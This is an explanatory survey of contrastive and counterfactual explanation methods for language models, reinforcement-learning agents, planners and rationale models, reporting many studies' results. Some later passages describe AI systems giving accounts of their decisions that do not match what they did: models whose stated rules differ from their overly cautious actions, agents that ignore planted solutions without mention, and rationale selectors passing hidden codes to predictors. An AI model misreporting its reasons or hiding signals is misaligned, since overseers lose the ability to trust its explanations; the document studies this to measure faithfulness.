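A language model that predicts the next word chooses from tens of thousands of alternatives. GPT-2, a model from 2019, continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary methods for scoring the importance of each input word tend to highlight "from". That word explains why the next one ends in "-ing", but it supports "walking" and "crying" just as well.

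Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, instead score each input word by its effect on the difference between two candidates. For an input word xᵢ, they compute

g*(xᵢ) = ∇[q(fact) − q(foil)]

where q is the model's score for a candidate and the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the numbers that represent xᵢ. They turn this gradient into a single score, either by adding up the sizes of its entries or by multiplying it by the word's own numbers. A slower version erases each input word in turn and measures how the difference changes. If erasing "from" lowers the scores of "barking" and "walking" by 5 each, its contrastive score is 0. If erasing "stop" lowers "barking" by 1 and raises "walking" by 1, its score is 2. In their example, "dog" explains why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" explains why it did not predict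 "walking".

Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" rules out "herself". On GPT-2 and a similar model, contrastive scores picked out the relevant word better overall than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random ones. The advantage was usually larger when the relevant word was further from the prediction. But this test assumes that the models rely on the grammatically relevant word, so it can't fully establish that the explanations are faithful.

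They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had given the higher probability. The students gave 4,000 answers. Random guessing would have been right half the time.

| Explanation shown | All cases | Cases where GPT-2 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% |
| Gradient, ordinary | 64.0% | 49.8% |
| Gradient, contrastive | 65.6% | 52.3% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1% | 47.3% |
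| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 52.3% |

The contrastive versions were significantly better, but only by about 1.5 percentage points. When GPT-2 was wrong, the students did little better than chance even with a contrastive explanation. They probably relied mostly on their own sense of which word was right, and an explanation that highlights a few words did little to correct it.

A model rejects too many words for anyone to read a separate explanation for each. Yin and Neubig therefore grouped 10,000 possible foils by how similar their explanations were across 500 sentences. When the predicted word was "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and other female pronouns. When it was "man", one group contained mostly inanimate nouns such as "ship" and "glass", but also "mouse" and "fish". One explanation can therefore cover many rejected words if the model uses similar evidence to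 reject them.

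## Why this action and not another

A classifier can choose between labels by comparing their scores for a single input, but an agent that acts over time has to compare what would happen after each action. A landing craft would steer left rather than right because of differences in the predicted landing spot, fuel use and risk of crashing.

Developers often train such agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from numerical rewards by trial and error. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state. Many agents also learn an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward they will collect if they take action a in state s and follow their policy from then on. These agents choose the action with the highest estimate. If the estimate is 5 for left and 4 for right, the craft goes left, but these numbers do little to explain why left is better.

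### Splitting the value into parts

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train the agent to keep a separate estimate for each type of reward, so that

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

where c stands for a type of reward. The landing craft might have these estimates:

| | Landing | Fuel | Risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +10 | −2 | −3 | 5 |
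| Right | +6 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Difference | +4 | −1 | −2 | +1 |

The last row explains the choice. Left is better by 4 on landing, but worse by 1 on fuel and 2 on risk. These differences are all in units of reward, so they can be added.

The list gets long when there are many types of reward, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. Its first part is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. The craft's disadvantages total 3, so the landing advantage of 4 is enough alone. The second part is the smallest set of disadvantages that makes every one of those advantages necessary. To find it, the method removes the smallest advantage from the first part and looks for the fewest disadvantages that outweigh what is left. Here nothing is left, so either disadvantage would be enough, and the method picks the larger one, risk. The resulting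 explanation is that the craft goes left for a better landing despite the greater risk, and it omits fuel.

If the landing advantage instead consisted of 2.5 for accuracy and 1.5 for staying upright, neither alone would outweigh the combined disadvantage of 3 for fuel and risk, so the first part of the explanation would need both. The second part would need both fuel and risk, because neither alone outweighs the 2.5 that remains when the smaller advantage is removed. The explanation would then include all four differences and be no shorter than the full list.

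The parts are useful only if the agent learns them correctly. An earlier method, HRA, updates each part as if the agent's next action would be the best one for that part. If the craft's next choice were the one in the table, HRA would use the landing value for going left (10) but the fuel and risk values for going right (−1 each), for a total of 8, although no action is worth more than 5. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every part using the action with the best total. They prove that the parts then converge to their correct values if the agent stores its estimates in a table, but the proof doesn't extend to neural networks.

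The comparison used a small grid world with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. The HRA agent stopped directly below the treasure and kept trying to move right, into a wall. It did this because it estimated that moving right would let it collect some gold later as well as the treasure, while moving up would end the game with only the treasure. The explanation was faithful to the agent's estimates, but it would have misled anyone who read it as a forecast.

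Decomposition can also reveal a problem in an agent that performs well. In a lunar-landing simulation, agents learned to land safely, but near the landing pad their choices depended almost entirely on *shaping rewards*, extra rewards that designers add to guide learning, such as one for approaching the pad. The penalty for crashing had hardly any influence.

### Tracing causes and effects

Reward differences don't show how an action would lead to the rewards. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues used a causal model of the environment to explain this. They studied an agent that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. They supplied a graph of which variables affect which others, with each arrow tied to an action. While the agent trained, a regression on its experience estimated the size of each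 effect.

The method explains an action by following the arrows from it to the rewards and reporting the first and last links. To explain why the agent didn't do something else, it also follows the arrows from the alternative and reports what differs. In one example, the agent has one supply depot and builds another, and the player asks why it didn't build barracks. Both actions help to destroy enemy units and buildings, so the difference is in the number of depots. The method contrasts the one depot the agent has with the three at which barracks would be the better choice under the causal model. But the sentence shown to players says only that the agent needs more depots. Including the number three would have made it a counterfactual explanation.

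Madumal and colleagues divided 120 people into four groups of 30, showed them clips of the game and asked them to predict the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one. The group with causal explanations averaged 10.90 out of 16, significantly more than the 8.97 for people who saw only which variables an action was likely to increase and the 8.53 for those who saw no explanation. A more detailed causal version averaged 10.20, which was not significantly better than either of those two groups. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8 points, so the people without causal explanations had learned very little. The explanations had no significant effect on trust.

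These explanations help people predict what the agent will do, but the agent never uses the causal model. Madumal and colleagues tested the model by using its fitted equations to predict the agent's actions. With linear regression, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, where the agent had four actions, but only 56.9% of the time in a simulated walking task. Even 94.7% accuracy doesn't show that the agent chose its actions for the reasons in the causal model.

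### Simulating the rejected action

If a simulator is available, people can watch what would have happened after the alternative action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) does this with agents that drive a car on a simulated motorway. The program makes the car take its second-best action, then follow its usual policy for several more steps, and shows the actual and alternative paths in one video.

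They trained three agents with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right. Participants watched four scenes of each agent and judged which of two rewards it cared about more. Each of the 115 people in the first study saw one kind of explanation, while the 49 people in the second saw all three. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Explanation | First study | Second study |
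|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 0.31 | not tested |
| Simulated outcomes | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward decomposition | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone. Unless the survey offered other options, only the combination beat chance, because the sample question has two possible answers and guessing should be right half the time. Amitai and colleagues, however, describe each kind of explanation as better than random guessing. They also describe an earlier experiment, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, in which reward decomposition significantly improved people's understanding only when combined with maps of what the agent was attending to.

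People didn't necessarily like what helped them. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last, and 28 ranked the simulated outcomes first.

The video changes only one action, and the car may then steer straight back to its original path. When the researchers chose scenes by the gap between the agent's Q-values, the two paths were almost identical. They therefore chose scenes in which the paths ended in states to which the agent assigned very different values.

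Q-values rest on the same assumption, since Q(s, a) is the value of taking one action and then following the usual policy. If the policy is optimal, no other continuation does better. But a poorly trained landing craft might handle the descent badly after turning right, even though a good descent was possible from there. A value of 4 for turning right would then reflect the craft's later mistakes as well as the turn itself.

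### Replanning around the alternative

A *planner*, a program that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal, can work out a new continuation. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, turn the user's alternative into a constraint, run the planner again and show the two plans side by side. They require an action by adding to the goal a condition that only this action can make true, and forbid an action by adding a condition that it would violate.

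In one example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to deliver two pallets and set up the shelves that will hold them. The original plan takes 20 minutes. A user asks why Tom moves from shelf 1 to shelf 2 after finishing its work. If the planner has to leave out that move, the plan takes 23.5 minutes, because Tom blocks Jerry's way to shelf 1 and has to fetch the second pallet itself. Another user might ask why Tom sets up shelf 6 instead of loading the pallet there. That swap makes the goal unreachable, because both robots end up holding pallets with no shelf ready, and a robot can't set up a shelf while carrying a pallet.

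People do seem to ask contrastive questions. Krarup and colleagues showed plans to 15 people and classed 151 of the participants' 168 questions as contrastive. Participants most often asked why the plan included an action at all (75 questions). Only 35 questions were about why it used one action rather than a particular other one.

A second study gave 20 people the planning tool, but half saw the two plans without highlighted differences or costs. Median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 with the highlighting and 3 without it. Both groups received alternative plans, so the study tested how to present a comparison, not whether comparing plans helps. It also measured satisfaction rather than understanding, and some participants still wanted to know the logic behind particular actions.

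Replanning can satisfy the wording of a question without addressing what the user wanted to know. When a user asked why Tom didn't set up shelf 4, the planner produced a 23-minute plan in which Tom set it up and then continued much as before. Krarup and colleagues then required the action to contribute to the goal. In the resulting 29-minute plan, Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and picked it up again.

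The planner may also fail to find a plan. In tests with 840 randomly generated questions, it found none within the time limit for 86, though those alternatives may still have been possible. Other alternatives led to better plans than the original, including one that was about a third shorter. The planner hadn't found that shorter plan earlier, so it had never rejected it. Likewise, when an alternative is worse, the comparison justifies the original plan but doesn't show that the planner had evaluated the alternative.

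### What language-model agents write down

Some agents have an explicit list of options. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) covers programs that choose among predefined ways of achieving a goal, each with its own conditions. An explanation can include options that the program ruled out because a condition failed, such as getting coffee from Ann's office when Ann is out.

An agent built on a language model may have no fixed list of actions to choose from. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that some of these agents can issue any string of text as an action. Even when the options are numbered, the same number can mean different things in different situations. Action "2" might mean hiding from a bear in one scene and facing a lion in another, so asking whether the agent would choose "2" again reveals little about its caution.

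Language-model agents can write down the options they reject. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) reproduces logs from a simulation in which agents decide whether to move to another block. In one entry, an agent running on OpenAI's o1-mini compared staying, worth 0.96 to itself and 210.40 to the whole system, with moving, worth 0.98 and 208.96. It moved, giving its own satisfaction as the reason. This resembles a reward decomposition, with a gain of 0.02 for the agent against a loss of 1.44 for the system. But the agent wrote the comparison as text, so these numbers may not have determined its choice.

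Such records are uncommon in software projects, where many of these agents work. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a file that lists each important decision and the alternatives considered, and describes it as the rarest of the recommended files in research software. *Lore* (2026) proposes storing this information with each code change, because developers usually lose the reasons for small decisions.

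*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested whether language models' stated reasons match their behaviour when they play poker. When the models had to label their decision explicitly, their action contradicted the label only 0.7% to 1.8% of the time. A program that instead inferred the decision from their free text reported mismatches of 22% to 26% for two models, largely because it mistook options mentioned in passing for the final choice. A record of a decision therefore needs to separate the chosen option from the rejected ones.

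A model's decisions do not always follow from its stated reasoning. Wang asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, to estimate its chance of winning a poker hand and the chance it needed to break even, and then to state and apply a rule. In one hand, it estimated a 42% chance of winning and needed 16.7% to break even. Its rule was to raise if the gap was more than five percentage points, but it only called, and dismissed raising because of the hand's "marginal strength". Of the 653 errors that Wang could classify, 218 were misapplied rules like this one, and 99.5% of those were too cautious. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. Caution therefore seems to have influenced many of its choices, and the remark about marginal strength may have been closer to the real reason for calling than the rule was.

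An agent may also pass over an option without considering it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) planted ready-made solutions where agents would come across them. On SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks, agents that found a solution but didn't use it didn't mention it in their reasoning more than 96% of the time. Written reasoning can leave out things that affected the model, but in these cases there is no sign that the agent weighed the solution and rejected it. If the agent were later asked why it hadn't used the solution, any reason it gave could be made up.

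*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) proposes that a language model explaining an agent's action should have to compare that action with the next-best one, but does not test this. Every explanation would then mention an alternative, though the agent may not have considered it.

Developers can check an agent's account of what it did more easily than its account of the options it considered but didn't take. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that independently records an agent's commands and file changes and scores how well the agent's own report matches that record. But if the agent only thought about an option, there is no command to record.

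False records can affect later decisions too. In *Claim Laundering* (2026), researchers gave models a log of an action that had failed, along with a false claim that it had succeeded. Most of the models stopped work in 84% to 96% of cases, although they could also see evidence of the failure.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, concludes that an agent's rationale records why it claims to have acted, not why it did. The survey recommends saving the model version, prompt and settings so that an auditor can try to reproduce the decision without relying on the agent's account. An auditor who can rerun a decision can also change its inputs, for example by removing the stated drawback of a rejected trade and checking whether the agent then makes that trade.

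## Models that give a justification with their answer

Most of the methods so far explain an already trained model. Around 2016, researchers began training networks to output a reason, called a *rationale*, with each answer. A rationale can be a selected part of the input or a newly written sentence.

### Selecting part of the input

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) divided a text model into two networks. A *selector* picks some of the words, and a *predictor* uses only those words as input. In one beer review, the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" is the rationale for a five-star rating of the beer's appearance.

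The selector's output is a *mask*, z, with a 1 for each word it keeps and a 0 for each word it drops. For a text x with the correct rating y, training minimises

‖pred(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is the predictor's error when given only the selected words. The sparsity term, with weight λ₁, penalises every word kept. The last term, with weight λ₂, penalises every switch between keeping and dropping words, which favours whole phrases. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁. The penalty for keeping three consecutive words in the middle of a review is then 3λ₁ + 2·2λ₁ = 7λ₁, while the penalty for keeping three separate words is 3λ₁ + 6·2λ₁ = 15λ₁.

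Ordinary gradient methods can't adjust a choice of 0 or 1, so the selector gives each word a probability of being kept. The training program draws a few masks at random and calculates the loss for each. Without labels showing which words are right, it adjusts the selector to make masks with low loss more likely, and adjusts the predictor to do better with the words it receives.

Lei and colleagues tested the model on 994 reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect of the beer. For appearance, the selector kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of these came from the marked sentences. It kept 7% of the words for smell and 7% for palate, and the share from the marked sentences was 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. A network that ranked words by attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to its internal summary of the text, scored 80.6% for appearance,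 88.4% for smell and 65.3% for palate.

Reviewers who like one aspect of a beer tend to like the others, so praise for the smell also predicts the rating for appearance. Lei and colleagues therefore trained the selector on reviews in which the ratings were less closely related.

### Writing the reason as text

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers explain the labels in a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair is labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence says that an adult is holding a stick, and the second says that an adult is walking away empty-handed. The explanation for the label "contradiction" is that holding a stick involves using one's hands.

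Camburu and colleagues trained networks to produce the label and the explanation in either order. In the label-first design, one network picks a label and then writes an explanation for it. In the explanation-first design, one network writes an explanation and another, trained separately, picks the label from that explanation alone. The researchers graded explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand, giving partial credit. For the label-first design, they counted only the 80 pairs that the network labeled correctly.

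| Design | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.01% | – |
| Label first | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explanation first | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

In the label-first design, the text can't affect the label, because the network produces the label first. Nearly two-thirds of the explanations for correct labels were wrong, so the network must often have reached the right label some other way. In the explanation-first design, the label has to come from the text, and accuracy is about two percentage points lower. The order may not account for all of the improvement in the explanations, since Camburu and colleagues chose the label-first network's settings for label accuracy and the other networks' settings for the quality of the text.

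Even when a model takes its label from the explanation, it may rely on the wording rather than the meaning. A network that read only the human explanations picked the right label 96.83% of the time. Some workers had used stock phrases, such as "just because… doesn't mean…" when one sentence neither implied nor contradicted the other. Camburu and colleagues replaced the most formulaic explanations, about 11% of the total, but subtler patterns of wording could still reveal the label.

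### Justifying a label for an image

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) built a system that justifies a label using visible evidence, without trying to describe how the network reached that label. The system identifies a bird as one of 200 species, then writes a sentence based on the image and the predicted species. A white neck and a black back would fit both a western grebe and a Laysan albatross, so a good justification for "western grebe" mentions the red eye.

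To encourage such details, training minimises

L − λ·E[p(C | w)]

where L penalises sentences that differ from people's descriptions of the image. The second term rewards a sampled sentence w if a separate classifier, which reads only the sentence, can identify the species C from it.

Two experienced bird watchers ranked sentences from five systems for 91 images. The full system had the best average rank, at 2.78. A system that was given only the species name, and wrote the same sentence for every bird of that species, came close at 2.92. The species name could also override the image. When the researchers labelled a cliff swallow as a painted bunting, the system described it as having a red belly and a blue head.

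Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, added a critic to catch such errors. The system writes 100 candidate sentences, looks for each phrase in the image, and chooses the fluent sentence whose phrases fit best. The critic learns from sentences with deliberate mistakes, such as "yellow beak" in place of "yellow belly". The critic makes the justification more likely to describe the bird correctly, but doesn't check whether the classifier used the features mentioned.

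In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) paired text with a highlighted region of the image. Their system answers a question about an image, such as whether a meal is healthy, then uses the question, image and answer to produce both parts of the explanation. For one unhealthy meal, the system mentions a hot dog in the text and highlights it in the image.

Park and colleagues showed people the correct answer and the system's explanation, but not the system's answer, and asked them to judge whether the system had answered correctly. Explanations raised their accuracy from 57.5% to 70.0% for questions about images, and from 51.5% to 80.5% for recognising activities. However, the explanation depends on the system's answer and can therefore reveal it. If the written explanation describes vacuuming and the correct answer is something else, people can tell that the system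 was wrong without learning why.

The highlighted regions also give reason to doubt that the explanations are faithful. For activities, the rank correlation with regions people had marked was 0.39 for the highlighted regions, but only 0.01 for the regions the network attended to when choosing its answer. *Attentive Explanations*, an earlier version of the work, noted that a model need not attend to the same evidence when it makes a decision and when it justifies it. The system seems to have learned to highlight the regions a person would, although attention is an imperfect guide to what a network uses.

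### Justifying a prediction to an outsider

Biran and McKeown turn a model's weights into sentences for people who don't know how the model works. For a linear model, they compare a feature's *effect* on the current prediction (its weight times its value) with its *importance* (its weight times its average value among training cases of the predicted class).

In the loan model, each £10,000 of debt adds 0.6 to the case for refusal. If refused applicants owe £20,000 on average, debt has an importance of 1.2. Someone who earns £15,000 and owes £1,000 is refused with a score of −0.16, but their debt has an effect of only 0.06. Biran and McKeown call this "missing evidence", because a feature that usually supports the prediction barely supports it here. They use similar labels for unusually strong evidence and for evidence against the prediction. Templates turn the labels into text, and sentences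 from Wikipedia explain what the features mean.

They tested the method on a model that predicted whether share prices would rise over ten business days. Thirty-three people without special financial experience made 1,948 choices in total to buy or avoid a share. The participants chose correctly 23.9% of the time with only the prediction, 29.1% with a written justification, and 32.2% with both text and a chart.

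These scores are low for a choice between two options. The reported precision and recall imply that about 79% of the shares rose, so buying every share would have been far more successful. They also imply that people bought about 22% of the shares without a justification and 31% with both text and a chart, so part of the improvement came from buying more often in a rising market. The percentage of purchases that rose in price also increased, from 57% to 68%, which suggests that the justifications helped people choose, but this is still below the roughly 79% expected from picking shares at random.

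### Scoring a rationale

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, and proposed two kinds of score. One measures overlap with the human highlights. The other measures how the model's output changes when it loses the rationale or sees nothing else:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

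Here m is the probability the model assigns to its original answer, x is the full input and r is the rationale. A good rationale has a high comprehensiveness score and, despite the name, a sufficiency score close to zero.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 that the review "The beer looks cloudy and pretty gross with no head" is negative, and its rationale is "pretty gross". Without those words the probability falls to 0.75, so comprehensiveness is 0.15. With only those words it is 0.88, so sufficiency is 0.02. The rationale is almost enough to produce the answer alone, but "cloudy" and "no head" also support it.

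If a person had highlighted "looks cloudy and pretty gross", the two selections would have two words in common out of five, an overlap of 0.4. DeYoung and colleagues count a match only when the overlap is above 0.5. They also calculate an F1 score, which combines the fraction of selected words that the person highlighted (here 1.0) with the fraction of highlighted words that the model selected (0.4). The F1 score here is 0.57.

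One explanation method can score higher than another on agreement with people but lower on faithfulness. On film reviews, attention weights scored 0.417 for agreement with human highlights, and LIME scored 0.280. But removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by an average of 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention weights. Agreement with people is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. Removal tests are also imperfect, because a text with missing words may be unlike anything the model saw in training, and the model's output may change for that reason alone.

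### Hidden codes and contradictory reasons

DeYoung and colleagues reported only overlap scores for models with a separate selector, because they considered such models faithful by construction. The predictor receives only the selected words, but it can also use information about which words the selector kept.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives a simple example of a rationale that is short and sufficient but explains nothing. The selector keeps only the first word of every negative review and only the last word of every positive one, so the predictor can recover the label perfectly from the word's position. Joint training can lead to such codes because it rewards any selection that helps the predictor. For one negative beer review that mentioned "swamp water", the 2016 design selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no".

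The proposed remedy adds another predictor, which is trained to predict the label from the words left out. Training rewards the selector when this predictor does badly, which discourages leaving out the real evidence. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) instead trains competing selectors, some of which select words to support the wrong class. This prevents a selector from using a comma as a code for one class, because a competitor can select commas too.

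However, *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) points out that a selector could pass on all the real evidence and still add a coded word at the beginning. The remaining words would contain nothing useful to the extra predictor, and the rationale would look complete, but the main predictor could rely on the code alone.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for such codes by training another network on the mask without any words. On film reviews, it predicted the decisions of the 2016 design 69.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a design that trains the selector and predictor separately, the figure was 54.2%. This shows that the masks contained information about the decision, but not that the predictors used it.

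The selected words can also mislead when the selector isn't using them as a code for its answer. In a made-up review, a viewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it is so short. The selector could base its decision on "Iran" and pass on only "disappointed", which would look like a sensible reason for a negative label. Jacovi and Goldberg propose predicting from the full text first, then selecting supporting words and checking that the model gives the same answer from those words alone, so that the words are treated as evidence for a decision already made rather than as its cause.

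Free-text explanations can also contradict each other, because ordinary training never compares the explanations for different inputs. A label-first model might write "a woman is a person" to explain why "a woman is in the park" implies "a person is in the park", but write that a woman is not a person to support a different label for another pair of sentences. Someone who saw only one of the explanations could not notice the contradiction.

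### What replaced these systems

Researchers still study selectors. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, showed that inserting a few words can change the rationale without changing the prediction, and attributed this partly to the models' tendency to select meaningless words. The 2016 design ensures only that the predictor saw no words other than those selected, since the selector could pass it the answer in code, but *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) still describes the design as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification.

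For free-text justifications, researchers moved from small, specialised networks to pretrained language models. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained models with 140 to 774 million parameters to write a label followed by a rationale. They used a single model for both because earlier work had found that this gave more accurate labels and better rationales than separate networks for predicting and explaining.

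By 2025 and 2026, general-purpose language models had largely taken over this role. They can give reasons for almost any answer without needing a dataset of human explanations for each task. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, as in Camburu and colleagues' explanation-first design. In that design, the network that chose the label saw only the explanation, but a language model can still read the original question when it writes its answer. Its answer therefore doesn't have to follow from the written reasoning, as Wang's poker experiments showed.

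## Whether a language model knows what would change its answer

A language model can answer counterfactual questions about its own decisions. If it has just refused a loan, someone can ask what would have led it to approve the application, and it might reply that an income of £40,000 would have been enough. Nobody has to run a search or inspect the model's weights. But the reply is only more text from the same model, and it is wrong if the model would still refuse the same application with an income of £40,000.

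### Asking the model for an edit

To test directly whether a model knows what would change its answer, researchers ask it a question and then have it propose an edit to the question that would change its answer. They put the edited question to the model in a new conversation and see whether the answer changes. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that a model's answer to the edited question depends significantly on whether it can still see its original answer and the editing instructions, so the new conversation is necessary.

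This tests validity. Testing minimality is harder, because it requires knowing how the model would answer after every smaller edit. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, solved this by using questions with very few features. In one task, the model used a person's age and education to judge whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. With 80 ages and 24 education levels, there are only 1,920 possible people, so the researchers asked each model about all of them and obtained its complete decision boundary. The other tasks were to judge whether a house cost more than $1.5 million (1,600 possible houses) and whether a patient had heart disease (1,936 possible patients).

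The distance of an edit was the average change across features, with each change divided by that feature's range. For example, changing someone's age by 8 years out of a possible 79 and their education by 2 levels out of 23 gives a distance of (0.10 + 0.09)/2, or about 0.09. If a distance of 0.04 would have been enough to change the answer, the edit overshoots by 0.05.

Mayne and colleagues gave seven models two versions of the request. The first asked only for a revised case that would get the other answer. The second asked for the smallest such change and explained how to calculate distance. The table shows averages across the models, with overshoot measured only for valid edits.

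| Task | Valid, any change | Overshoot | Valid, smallest change | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House price | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When the models could make any change, their edits were nearly always valid but much larger than necessary. To raise a house's price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Most people would expect such a house to cost more than $1.5 million, so the edit tells us almost nothing about where o3's decision boundary is.

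When the models had to make the smallest change that would alter their answer, they usually changed too little. On the income task, the share of edits that changed the answer ranged from 67% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to about 10% for two DeepSeek models. Across all three tasks, the models found the nearest valid input only 15% of the time. An edit that is too small is worse than one that is too large, at least for someone who plans to act on it, because they would make the change and get the same answer as before.

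The researchers examined whether unstable decision boundaries or poor arithmetic caused these failures. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its invalid edits stayed invalid under every wording, which suggests that an unstable boundary was not the main cause. Poor arithmetic may account for some of the errors by models without step-by-step reasoning, which picked the nearest of four houses only 58% to 72% of the time. The three reasoning models picked correctly at least 98% of the time and still failed the main test.

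The written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 70B suggests another cause. In the 30 examples the researchers read, it compared distances correctly but treated the boundary as belonging to another model that it could not examine, and it never tried to predict its own answer. When the researchers told it to consider at least five candidates and predict its answer to each, validity on the house task rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

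### Why size helped in one study and not the other

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results. They asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own classifications would change. Validity rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. On film reviews, it averaged 4% for the smallest Llama model and 89% for the largest. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance.

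Much of the disagreement comes from the range of model sizes. The smallest model in the 2025 study had 27 billion parameters, and in Kalyvas and colleagues' results the improvement had mostly levelled off by that size. From the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to the 72-billion-parameter one, average validity fell from 89% to 87% on film reviews and stayed at 94% on sentence pairs. The 12-point figure mainly reflects the difference between very small and medium-sized models.

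The tasks also require different knowledge. In one of Kalyvas and colleagues' examples, a review that calls a film "dull, predictable" becomes one that calls it "engaging, enjoyable". Anyone who knows English would expect this edit to change any competent classifier's output. A model can therefore make the edit without any particular information about its own behavior, and larger models are better at editing text. The exact age at which a particular model will start to predict an income above $50,000 is much harder to guess.

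Finally, the two studies define a small change differently. Kalyvas and colleagues measure how much of the original text stays the same, because nobody can search all possible texts for the smallest edit that works. This measure can't detect overshooting, because replacing one word counts as a small change even if it moves the review far past the boundary.

They also had the models first list the words responsible for their classification and then change only those. The edits usually stayed closer to the original and matched people's highlights better, but validity didn't consistently improve, and for the three largest Qwen models it fell on both tasks. This resembles DeYoung and colleagues' finding that agreement with people is weak evidence of faithfulness.

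### Simulatability gain

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't identify the point at which the decision would change. If a model refuses a loan and explains that the applicant "owes too much for their income", an observer can't tell how much debt would be acceptable, but can expect that the model would be more likely to approve someone with the same income and less debt. The indirect test measures whether a model's explanations help an observer make such predictions.

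Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) developed a version of this test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* because older tests were becoming ineffective. A common method was to plant a misleading hint in a question and check whether the model mentioned it when explaining its answer. Newer models follow such hints less often, which leaves little to measure. The paper quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

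In their test, an observer sees a model's answer to one case and predicts its answer to a similar case, first without the model's explanation and then with it. If A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, the *normalized simulatability gain* is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Suppose an observer predicts a model's decisions on 20 loan applicants and gets 14 right without explanations and 16 right with them. The gain is (0.8 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7) = 0.33, so the explanations removed a third of the errors. An observer who improved from 18 right to 20 would also get two more right, but the gain would be 1 because no errors remained. If the explanations reduced the number right from 14 to 13, the gain would be −0.17.

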